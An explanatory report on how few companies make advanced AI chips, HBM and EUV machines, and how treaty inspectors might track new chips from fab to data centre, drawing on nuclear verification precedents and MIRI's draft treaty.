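# The concentration of advanced chip manufacturing and the monitoring of new AI hardware

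## What goes into an AI chip, and what does it mean to monitor its production?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that takes up most of an AI model's running time. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre to train the largest models. Since about 2023, researchers in AI governance have suggested that governments could agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance by tracking the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. A chip is a physical object in one place, and very few companies can manufacture it. Monitoring production means counting chips as they leave the factories and following each one to the data centre where it will be used.

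How feasible that is depends on what can be counted at each stage. For most of the production process there is no finished AI chip to count, only a file, a patterned disc or a stack of memory. This section uses Nvidia's Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit), which began shipping in August 2026, as an example. Companies rarely publish how long each manufacturing step takes, so the durations that follow are rules of thumb.

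### From a file to a two-tonne rack

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. *NVIDIA宣布採用台積電3奈米製程的 Vera Rubin AI 超級電腦全面量產*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the company had put 15,000 engineer-years into the Vera Rubin platform, which comprises the Rubin GPU and the chips around it. Designing one generation usually takes a few years, and the teams for successive generations overlap. The finished design is a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire, so inspectors would have no chips to count at this stage.

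Nvidia then sends the file to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. This handover is called the tape-out. The first physical objects TSMC makes are masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A modern chip needs dozens of masks, and making the set takes some weeks. TSMC can reuse the masks, so you can't tell how many chips it makes from the number of masks.

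The masks go to a chip factory, called a fab, which makes many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer, project a mask's pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern in, add material and polish, then repeat the process for the next layer. For the finest layers, the fab uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of 13.5 nm wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A fab without them can sometimes make similar patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) equipment. This method, called DUV multi-patterning, is slower and wastes more chips. A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three to five months in the fab.

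TSMC makes the Rubin GPU on its "3 nm" process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The number once referred to the size of the smallest feature on the chip. Sastry and colleagues note that it no longer matches any physical size, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

Each finished wafer holds a grid of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A Rubin GPU uses two of these dies, which together have 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. PC Gamer described each die as about as large as TSMC's process allows. The usual limit is roughly 26 by 33 mm, and about sixty dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for at most thirty GPUs. Fabs measure their output in wafers per month, so a line that finished 10,000 of these wafers a month could supply at most 300,000 GPUs. The real number is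 lower because some dies are defective, and foundries keep the exact share that work (the yield) secret. A wafer count therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of chips. It is also hard to tell how many of those chips are for AI without checking the designs, since the same lines make phone and PC processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimated that the four leading US designers of AI chips accounted for only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025.

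A different set of companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of thinned, stacked memory dies that feed data to the logic die fast enough to keep it busy. The companies produce it on their own wafers, and the whole process, including stacking, takes around half a year. One Rubin GPU carries 288 GB of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading designers' AI chips.

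Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections between them dense enough. Advanced packaging takes weeks, perhaps two months, and after it the product is recognisable as an AI chip for the first time.

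Even then, a monitoring body would have to decide what counts as one chip. PC Gamer treated the Rubin package as two GPUs, while Tom's Hardware called it one GPU with two dies. Mixing the two conventions in a register would produce errors of a factor of two, which counting packages avoids. Chips also differ greatly in computing power, so analysts often convert totals into H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

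Testing happens before and after packaging. Technicians probe the dies while they are still on the wafer, to avoid attaching a faulty die to expensive memory, and they run the finished packages under heat and load for days or weeks. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) do much of this work across the industry, on chips that others have made. Rejected parts complicate the accounting, because they look like chips, some of them partly work, and their owner will report them as scrapped.

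Server assembly is far more spread out than the earlier stages of production. Four Rubin GPUs and two ordinary processors go into a tray, and eighteen trays make a rack of 72 GPUs that weighs nearly two tonnes. Foxconn is the main manufacturer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI platform with TSMC chips enters production* (2026), but NVIDIA (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries that supply or build the platform. Assembling and testing a rack takes days to weeks. Installing it takes a few more weeks if the data centre already has the electricity and cooling water, and much longer if it does not.

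The public milestones fit these figures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed the tape-out in August 2025. In January 2026 he announced that Vera Rubin was in "full production", arguing that it had to be to arrive that year. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments were beginning. The first systems therefore shipped about a year after tape-out and about eight months after Huang announced full production.

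"Full production" is a loose term, though. Nvidia was still "ramping into" it on 31 May, and *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) described Taiwanese server makers in late August as relying on older products until volume production picked up. At any time, a large share of the new chips exists only as half-finished wafers and stacks of memory, so a monitoring system that looked only at finished products would detect them months late.

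### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

An agreement on AI hardware would require finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and checking what chips are used for. These tasks need different tools, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Existing chips are scattered and often undocumented. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, and that governments might not be able to locate many. Production monitoring only tracks chips made after it starts, so it doesn't help governments find these older ones.

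Checks on how AI chips are used take place at the data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, lists some ways to do this in its *Summary* of a longer technical paper. Data centres could log their workloads for later audit, inspectors could re-run a fraction of those workloads on hardware that both sides trust, or outside observers could try to classify the work from its power draw and network traffic.

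MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, arguing that many data centres have nothing to do with training AI and that the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

The reason a count matters shows up in the arithmetic of inspections. Suppose an owner has *C* chips on a register and secretly uses *n* of them for a forbidden training run, and suppose that examining any one of those *n* chips would expose the run with probability *q*. A random inspection misses with probability 1 − *qn*/*C*, and *s* inspections all miss with probability (1 − *qn*/*C*)^*s*. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors need

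*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *qn*/*C*).

This simplifies a formula of Shavit's. Under his assumptions, if an owner of 100,000 H100s uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, only about 770 chip inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching it. But the formula holds only if *C* is the true total. A chip that was never registered can't be sampled, so an owner with a hidden stock can pass every inspection.

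### Where the idea came from

Much of the case for tracking new chips goes back to three works from 2023 and 2024. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews half a century of nuclear agreements to see which kinds of verification worked. The strongest systems had no known major failures. An earlier safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities, which a state has reported and opened to inspection, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting.

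Baker applied that lesson to chips by listing the ways they could escape a count. A declared fab could under-report its output or run machines that inspectors don't know about. A state could build a covert fab, a chip factory hidden from the monitoring body. Somebody could also divert declared chips from the monitored chain by taking them from a warehouse, a lorry or a plant that claims to destroy old hardware. Baker named a detection method for each route, mostly with a nuclear precedent, and presented the result as an illustration of feasibility, not a policy suggestion.

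He also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect at some distance and chips leave no such trace. On the other hand, the supply chain for high-end chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium.

Shavit's paper, published at about the same time, made the count part of a larger monitoring scheme. Chips would log traces of what they computed, inspectors would sample chips and check the logs, and a consortium of governments would keep a directory of who owned which chip. To fill the directory, the consortium would count production at the fabs and maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each item from manufacture to installation. Fewer than two dozen sites could then make chips at 14 nm or below. If a wafer or die went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

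*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, finds no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging at comparable scale or yield. Shavit's view that the steps after the fab are less concentrated therefore looks out of date for today's leading AI chips, though it holds for packaging in general.

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argued that computing hardware suits governance because it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide it), quantifiable, and made by a very concentrated supply chain. They proposed, among other things, an international registry of AI chips. They judged that it would be very hard to build a fab that made untraced "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. They left open how to put a tamper-proof identifier on each chip at reasonable cost, and warned that a registry could threaten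 privacy or help an oppressive government.

By 2025, treaty drafts included monitoring of AI chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains an article that would require monitoring AI chips from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. Any plant where tracking proved impossible would have to stop making AI chips. The draft would also let the treaty's council cap annual production to guard against breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks the agreement and builds up forbidden capacity before others can respond.

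### The argument, step by step

The reasoning behind these proposals is short: there are few producers, so there are few places to watch, so a complete count of new chips is possible. Spelled out, it needs rather more than that:

- Every new AI chip powerful enough to matter requires advanced logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging.
- Only a few plants can supply each of these, and everyone knows where they are.
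- Inspectors at those plants can count what leaves. They might use portal monitoring, the continuous checking of everything that goes out through a site's exits, or a material balance, which tests whether opening stock plus production equals recorded removals plus closing stock.
- Chips do not vanish in quantity between the plant and the data centre.
- Nobody can build a covert fab and use it for long without others noticing.

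Concentration is directly relevant to the claim about the number of plants. It also helps with covert fabs, because a hidden factory would need machines that very few companies sell. But it does not give inspectors access to plants or settle how powerful a chip must be to matter. The lack of a clear threshold is a problem if a state can make up for weaker chips by making more of them.

*How to Catch a GPU* says covert fabs for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because of their size and complexity. Even if that changed, the survey predicts that hidden data centres would still be harder to find, so the search for existing capacity would fail before fab monitoring did. Sastry and colleagues were more cautious, writing in 2024 that the supply chain could change over time, which could affect how far anyone can govern it.

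## How few companies and factories make the parts?

A monitoring body needs a list of places to watch before it can count new AI chips. Outside China that list is short, though its length depends on whether one counts companies, sites or countries. Each count matters for a different part of the job, because inspectors audit a company's books, monitor a site's exits, and need a government's permission to be there.

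The table shows the situation in autumn 2026. It counts each campus as one site, however many buildings it has. No official list of sites exists, so the site counts are based on the companies' announcements about what they make where, and could be off by one or two. The counts exclude plants that have not begun volume production.

| Step | Companies | Sites | Countries | Largest supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
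| Leading-edge logic (5 nm and below) | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | about 9 | 4 (Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Ireland) | TSMC, about 90% of capacity |
| HBM | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | about 7 | 3 (South Korea, Taiwan, Japan) | SK Hynix, 50% of the market |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 1 (TSMC), plus subcontractors for some steps | about 5 | 1 (Taiwan) | TSMC, nearly all |
| EUV machines | 1 (ASML) | 1 for final assembly | 1 (Netherlands) | ASML, all |
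| Mirrors, laser and light source for EUV machines | 3 (Carl Zeiss, Trumpf, ASML's subsidiary Cymer) | about 3 | 2 (Germany, United States) | one supplier for each part |

Of the three logic companies, TSMC has by far the most advanced capacity. It runs four of the nine sites, at Tainan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan and at Phoenix in Arizona. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in its *Methodology* that TSMC has 85 to 95% of world capacity at 5 nm and below. TSMC's share is usually lower in market-share tables because they cover every kind of chip a foundry makes. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue and Samsung 5.9%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Intel isn't in TrendForce's top ten because it mostly manufactures its own processors.

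Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), which expected TSMC's first in the third quarter. But those products were a phone chip and a laptop processor, which have small dies, and a large AI die is much harder to make without defects. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* (2026), Samsung's major target was still to improve its 2 nm yield.

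Samsung has won orders for AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, and holds a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC. A government that restricts exports can get most of the effect by controlling the dominant supplier, but inspectors who want a complete register also need to cover plants with small shares. Groq's earlier chips kept their working data in memory on the logic die and needed neither HBM nor CoWoS. If the Groq 3 LPU does the same, inspectors posted only at memory and packaging plants will miss it.

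The HBM market is more evenly split, and its shares change quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The same three companies had a smaller combined share, 87%, of the whole market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM. CXMT, a Chinese company not listed in the HBM table, had 10%.

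Packaging is the most concentrated manufacturing step, both by company and by country. Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. Epoch's figures, which come from industry analysts because TSMC does not publish its own, put capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected by the end of 2026. TSMC has opened new buildings and sites to add this capacity, and it passes some steps to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE. A half-finished package may therefore move from one company to another, so inspectors would have to record it at both.

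### The machine behind the newest chips

All the logic plants in the table depend on EUV lithography, and all three HBM makers use it for some layers of their newest memory. The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern it can print. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines) that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

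*k* × *λ* / NA.

Here *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor *k* depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. With *k* = 0.3, the best DUV machines (193 nm light, NA of 1.35) reach about 43 nm. A standard EUV machine (13.5 nm light, NA of 0.33) reaches about 12 nm. A newer type, High-NA EUV, has an NA of 0.55 and reaches about 7 nm.

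Producing 13.5 nm light is difficult. Inside the machine, a generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A powerful laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a plasma so hot that it radiates at the right wavelength. Air and glass both absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses, as it would in older machines. Each mirror is a stack of very thin alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a nearly perfect one reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. The mask is also a mirror. After eleven reflections, about 2% of the light (0.7^11) reaches the wafer. During printing, the mask and the wafer slide past the beam in opposite directions, and the machine has to keep them aligned to about a nanometre.

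ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists a speed of 230 wafers an hour for its current standard machine, up from 160 for the previous model.

ASML sells a few dozen EUV machines a year. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 sold in 2025, four of them High-NA, and 44 in 2024. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could build about 65 standard machines that year, planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reported 17 EUV machines sold for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about €240 million each.

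ASML shipped its first EUV machine for volume production in 2018. It had sold roughly 300 by the end of 2025, and this year's output should bring the total to more than 360. The number installed is harder to determine because some of the earliest machines have probably gone out of use.

AI logic needs only a small part of this fleet. Epoch's estimates imply that the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 380,000 leading-edge logic wafers in 2025. EUV machines average less than their rated speed over a year because real production uses more light per wafer than the rating assumes and because the machines stop for maintenance. If they average half their rated speed and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can print about 50,000 wafers a year, and eight could have printed all 380,000. HBM would need a few more. A register of EUV machines therefore helps against covert fabs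 only if it is almost complete, since eight machines are less than 3% of a fleet of three hundred. Fortunately, the machines are hard to lose track of, because each weighs more than 150 tonnes and ASML's own engineers install and service it.

### Why nobody else sells one

Nikon and Canon once led the lithography market, and both explored EUV but gave it up when it still looked as if it might never work at a useful speed. ASML spent about two decades and several billion euros getting it to work, and now has a monopoly on EUV machines. Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for the development by investing in ASML in 2012.

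A newcomer would have to repeat most of that work, and it would also need suppliers. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its Strategic report, but a handful of them make parts that nobody else can. One of these is Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. According to longform.social, a blog that went through ASML's 2025 accounts, ASML had lent Carl Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of the year, up from €1.4 billion, so that Zeiss could expand production. On the blog's reading, ASML considers a second source for such EUV parts uneconomic because the parts are too unusual and complex. ASML also owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which makes the light source. A rival would probably have to build its own mirror maker from scratch.

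Five companies, TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, buy nearly all of ASML's machines, and each has tuned its manufacturing process to them over many years. Switching to another company's machine would mean redoing much of that work and risking a fab that costs tens of billions of dollars on an unproven tool.

The best reason to expect a competitor to ASML is that the market is so attractive now. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028, some customers are already asking about machines for 2030, and ASML has finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers. Buyers facing shortages and higher prices would normally welcome a second vendor. But a company that started today would have to compete with the machines ASML sells in the late 2030s, and ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. Money alone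 probably can't close that gap in a few years. A government willing to lose money for a decade or more might succeed, and the Chinese state is the most likely to try.

### Why logic and memory stay concentrated

No single company has a monopoly on logic or HBM, and Samsung competes in both. Few others have joined, partly because of the cost. A large leading-edge fab costs between $20 billion and $30 billion, and its owner has to fill it with orders before a newer process makes it less valuable. TSMC can do that more easily than anyone else. TrendForce put TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at about $40 billion, some twelve times that of Samsung's foundry business.

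Yield is probably harder to buy than a building. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of *D* defects per square centimetre. The share of working dies is then

*Y* = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of a die. A phone processor covers about 1 cm², and a very large AI die covers about 8.6 cm². On a mature process with *D* = 0.05, about 95% of the phone dies work and about 65% of the AI dies. On a new process with *D* = 0.3, the phone chip still yields 74%, but the AI die falls to 8%. At Epoch's median price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and sixty large dies per wafer, each good AI die costs about $500 on the mature process and over $4,000 on the new one. The model exaggerates the difference, since designers can sell some flawed dies with the faulty parts switched off. It still explains why Samsung and Intel can launch a small 2 nm chip early and remain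 far from competing with TSMC for large AI dies.

Engineers lower *D* mainly by making a lot of wafers. They examine the dies that fail, trace the defect to a particular machine or step, change something, and see whether the next batches have fewer defects. A fab with more orders improves faster, which brings it more orders. TSMC also does much of this learning on phone chips, which are small enough to be profitable while defects are still common.

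The hard part of making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacking the dies. If a stack has twelve memory dies and each one bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks are usable. At 97% per die, only 69% are, so a company that is slightly worse at each step can end up far behind.

Customers also have to approve the product, which is called qualification. When packaging fails, the memory is lost along with the logic die, so chip designers are wary of a supplier whose stacks they haven't tested at length. Bad stacks are expensive because memory accounts for most of an AI chip's component cost, while Epoch AI estimates that logic made up only 13% at the end of 2025. Qualification can hurt even a company with ample factories. Samsung's share of the HBM market fell from 40% to 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the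 HBM Market*. Samsung's recovery followed reports that AMD and then Nvidia had accepted its HBM3E, the main HBM generation at the time.

Packaging suppliers face a similar barrier. Using several suppliers for the same material makes the process harder to control, because their products bend and expand differently with heat, TrendForce reported from a TSMC presentation. TSMC plans to set the conditions for validating a new package a year before mass production, and to publish them for comment six months before that, so a late supplier misses a whole generation. Even TSMC had poor yields when it introduced a new version of its CoWoS packaging for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A mask change fixed the problem in late 2024, according to Epoch.

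A severe shortage has not brought in new HBM makers from outside China. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. The buyers preferred to finance a company that already knew how to make HBM.

### Which lines make mostly AI chips

The plants in the table differ in what else they produce. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

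Epoch later gave a lower figure for packaging, roughly 80–85%, when it launched its components explorer, mostly because that figure describes a later period. The packaging shortage was at its worst around the end of 2024. The four designers took 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of that year and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they could fill it, and their share for the remaining quarters of 2025 was 83%, 86% and 84%. For 2025 as a whole, the quarterly model behind these figures gives about 87%. The older estimate is probably a few points higher than that because it compared the year's chips with capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, when TSMC had less of it. The quarterly model also puts logic slightly lower, at about 10%, and HBM at about 90%.

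Nvidia alone accounted for 59% of CoWoS, 69% of HBM and 7% of logic. Some of the capacity outside the four designers' share went to AI chips from companies Epoch does not track (Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and the Chinese designers), and some stood idle. The true AI share of packaging output must therefore be higher than 87%.

An inspector on a CoWoS packaging line can assume that every chip is an AI chip and ask the owners to explain any exceptions. On leading-edge logic lines, however, about nine in ten wafers in 2025 were not for the four designers. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. The owners of those other wafers would not be part of an agreement on AI and would have strong reasons to keep their designs secret.

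The mixture also makes small errors in fab records more serious. Epoch's figures imply a world output of about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. If fab records missed 1% of them, 38,000 wafers would be unaccounted for, a tenth of what the four designers used all year. At sixty large dies per wafer and a yield of 65%, those wafers would provide about 1.5 million working dies, enough for more than 700,000 GPUs with two dies each. A 1% error in the packaging lines' records would hide only a little over 1% of the AI chips. The missing dies would be useless until packaged, usually with HBM, so the packaging plants give a second chance to notice them.

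Inspectors could partly sort AI chips from other chips by die size, without seeing the design files. A wafer holds hundreds of phone chip dies but only about sixty Rubin dies. Size alone is not enough to identify an AI chip, though, because gaming GPUs, some server processors and network switches are large too, and a designer could split an AI chip into smaller dies.

HBM is a less clear case than its 90% figure suggests. Its makers produce the memory dies in DRAM fabs that also make ordinary memory for phones and computers. Even at SK Hynix, the market leader, HBM brought in only about 40% of DRAM revenue at the end of 2024. HBM dies differ from ordinary ones in having vertical wiring that runs through them, and only the steps that add this wiring and stack the dies serve AI almost exclusively. An inspector could therefore count HBM more easily at those steps than across the whole fab, where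 it is mixed with other products.

TrendForce reported that demand for AI server chips kept TSMC's 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm logic capacity fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch expects AI's share of leading-edge wafers to rise as Nvidia moves to 3 nm with Rubin. AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for capacity because logic is a small part of an AI chip's cost. If AI chips used a third of the wafers, an error of 1% of the fabs' wafers would amount to 3% of AI production instead of 10%.

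## How would inspectors follow a new chip from the factory to the data centre?

Nobody has yet inspected chip plants under a treaty, so any account of how it would work has to borrow from proposals and from older inspections of missiles and uranium. The nearest thing to a legal text is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty. Its first three paragraphs provide the following:

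1. The treaty's technical body coordinates the monitoring of plants that make AI chips or might be making them, and of the key inputs to chip production. The purpose is to track every new AI chip from production until someone installs it in a declared cluster, and to stop an unmonitored supply chain from forming. Monitoring starts with fabrication and covers HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, as well as sale, transfer and installation.
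2. If tracking at a plant is "not feasible or implemented", the plant stops making AI chips. It can start again once the technical body declares that acceptable measures are in place.
3. If the owner closes a monitored plant or converts it to other work, the technical body oversees the change. Monitoring ends if that goes satisfactorily.

The halt puts the burden on the plant's owner and its government, because the factory stays idle for as long as they keep inspectors waiting. But it would be hard to enforce at a logic fab, which makes phone chips on the same lines as AI chips. Inspectors could confirm that AI chip production had stopped only if they could already tell the two apart, which is much of what tracking requires. A packaging plant that handles almost only AI chips is easier to shut. The paragraph also gives no grace period. If the treaty took effect before TSMC's packaging sites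 were equipped for monitoring, most of the world's supply of AI chips would stop that day, so the technical body would come under heavy pressure to accept weak measures.

The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. The table lists checks that the annex might include. Many of them come from the appendix where Baker lists the escape routes. The rows on masks, die counts and memory apply the same approach in more detail.

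| Step | Record or sensor | Cheating it would catch | Cheating it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and capacity | Lists of plants and machines, satellite images | A large plant left off the list | Output above the declared level |
| Check plant design | Floor plans, measurements on site | Hidden rooms and exits | Misuse of a declared room |
| Register masks and wafer lots | Mask inventory, the fab's production log | Wafers with no registered product | An AI die registered as something else |
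| Count dies at test | Tester results for each wafer | Working dies missing from the total | Working dies recorded as faulty |
| Match HBM to packages | Stack numbers, X-rays of packages | Memory that leaves without a logic die | AI chips that use no HBM |
| Assign serial numbers | Numbers on the package and in the chip | Swapped chips | Chips that never received a number |
| Monitor the exits | Fence sensors, scales, scanners | Shipments outside the declared exits | Declared boxes with false labels |
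| Seal transport | Numbered seals, GPS, cameras | Theft on the way | Chips removed before sealing |
| Confirm installation | Random checks of serial numbers | Chips that never arrived | Removal after the visit |

### Checking the plant itself

A declaration is useful even when a government means to cheat. Baker points out that self-reporting forces a liar to supply details that inspectors can compare with other evidence. Syria, for instance, bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, that it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

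The most important detail about a chip plant is its capacity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This would be a loose limit. An EUV machine that prints 50,000 wafers a year at half its rated speed would print 60,000 at 60%. If the extra 10,000 wafers all carried large AI dies, and 65% of the dies worked, they would supply nearly 200,000 Rubin GPUs. Inspectors who count the machines can tell when a plant declares more output than is possible, but the plant can still hide large-scale production within that limit.

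The IAEA's review of plant designs is the model for checking the building. A state gives the agency information on the design, including the floor plan. Inspectors visit during and after construction, look around, measure rooms with simple tools, and compare what they find with satellite images. Sometimes they bring equipment that can detect underground rooms or changes to a room. Baker explains that the practice stops a state from building a plant in which violations would be easy to hide, and gives the agency accurate plans for later inspections.

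The timing of the review has mattered a great deal. States originally had to submit a facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's board asked states in 1992 to submit designs as soon as they decided to build. Iran accepted this rule but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. In 2009 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant already under construction at Fordow, shortly before Western governments made the site public.

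Most of the chip plants that matter are already built, which would make inspection harder from the start. Inspectors could compare the owner's plans with records from the builders and the electricity company. An EUV machine would be difficult to hide in a spare room because it needs a very stable cleanroom floor, a lot of headroom and roughly a megawatt of power. New plants could be designed for easier inspection. MIRI's draft notes that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities this way. A fab could, for example, have separate exits for finished wafers and scrap.

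### Masks, dies and false scrap

Inside a fab, software logs each lot, usually 25 wafers in a closed box, at every machine it passes through. Inspectors could receive a copy of this log and a list of which product each mask set prints. They could then pull a lot from the line and check that its pattern matches the registered product. Wasil and colleagues propose sampling chips midway through production to check for any security features that an agreement requires.

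For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed someone with experience of hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because software enforces approvals, engineers test for anomalies, and several people sign off. These checks would help against a lone employee, but much less if the managers wanted the change, because they control the approvals. For this reason, Baker's earlier appendix also proposes instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, that measure production without relying on the fab's own records.

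Once the wafers are finished, a fab could hide good dies by reporting them as scrap. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers with 60 large AI dies each, and 65% of the dies work, but it reports a yield of 55%. It would then record 330,000 working dies and 270,000 rejects, but 60,000 of those rejects would work, enough for 30,000 Rubin GPUs.

Inspectors can check whether working dies have been counted as rejects by asking to see the rejects. The layout of the wafer fixes the number of dies, so the fab must be able to show inspectors all 270,000. If the working dies are still among them, they make up 22% of the total, and retesting 20 dies at random would find at least one with a probability of about 99%. A fab that cheats carefully would therefore replace them with 60,000 other dies. In many modern chips, the tester writes an identity that includes the die's original position on the wafer, which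 would expose a substitute that still powers up. This identity cannot be read from a completely dead die, so dead substitutes could pass unless every die also carries a visible mark.

A foundry could not easily falsify yield without the designer's help, because a designer that pays for wafers watches its yield closely and would complain about losing ten percentage points. That protection disappears when one company both designs and makes the chip, or when a government directs both the designer and the foundry.

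"Scrap" is also ambiguous, because designers still sell some flawed dies. Under MIRI's draft, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. The same rule could apply to bare dies. Alternatively, Baker suggests storing discarded chips until they are obsolete. Dies would need little storage space, as the 270,000 rejects in the example weigh only about 400 kg.

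Memory shipments provide a separate set of records. An HBM maker logs the stacks it ships, and the packaging plant logs the stacks it receives and the package each one goes into. The two companies usually have different owners and are often in different countries, so a false entry would go unnoticed only if both made it. Inspectors could also use the records for a material balance across the supply chain.

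### Is an AI chip easy to recognise?

Inspectors need to know which products to follow. The notes to Article VI in MIRI's draft call AI chips "easily differentiated" from others made with the same processes, because they have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. The notes also say that monitoring chip production is more complicated than monitoring missile production, because it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outward appearance. Both can be true, because an inspector can see the matrix circuits in the design file but not by looking at a closed box of wafers.

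The easiest place to recognise an AI chip is the packaging plant, where an X-ray shows the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the logic die. This test works for most of the accelerators on sale in 2026. It would also flag some supercomputer processors and network chips, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous. More seriously, it would miss AI chips without HBM, such as Groq's earlier chips and Rubin CPX, an accelerator Nvidia announced in 2025 that used ordinary graphics memory.

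Inspectors could also run a chip and measure how fast it multiplies matrices, but the chip's own software might interfere with the test. Wasil and colleagues describe a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware detected when the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed the mining down. A designer could use the same method to make a chip run slowly whenever it detected the inspectors' test.

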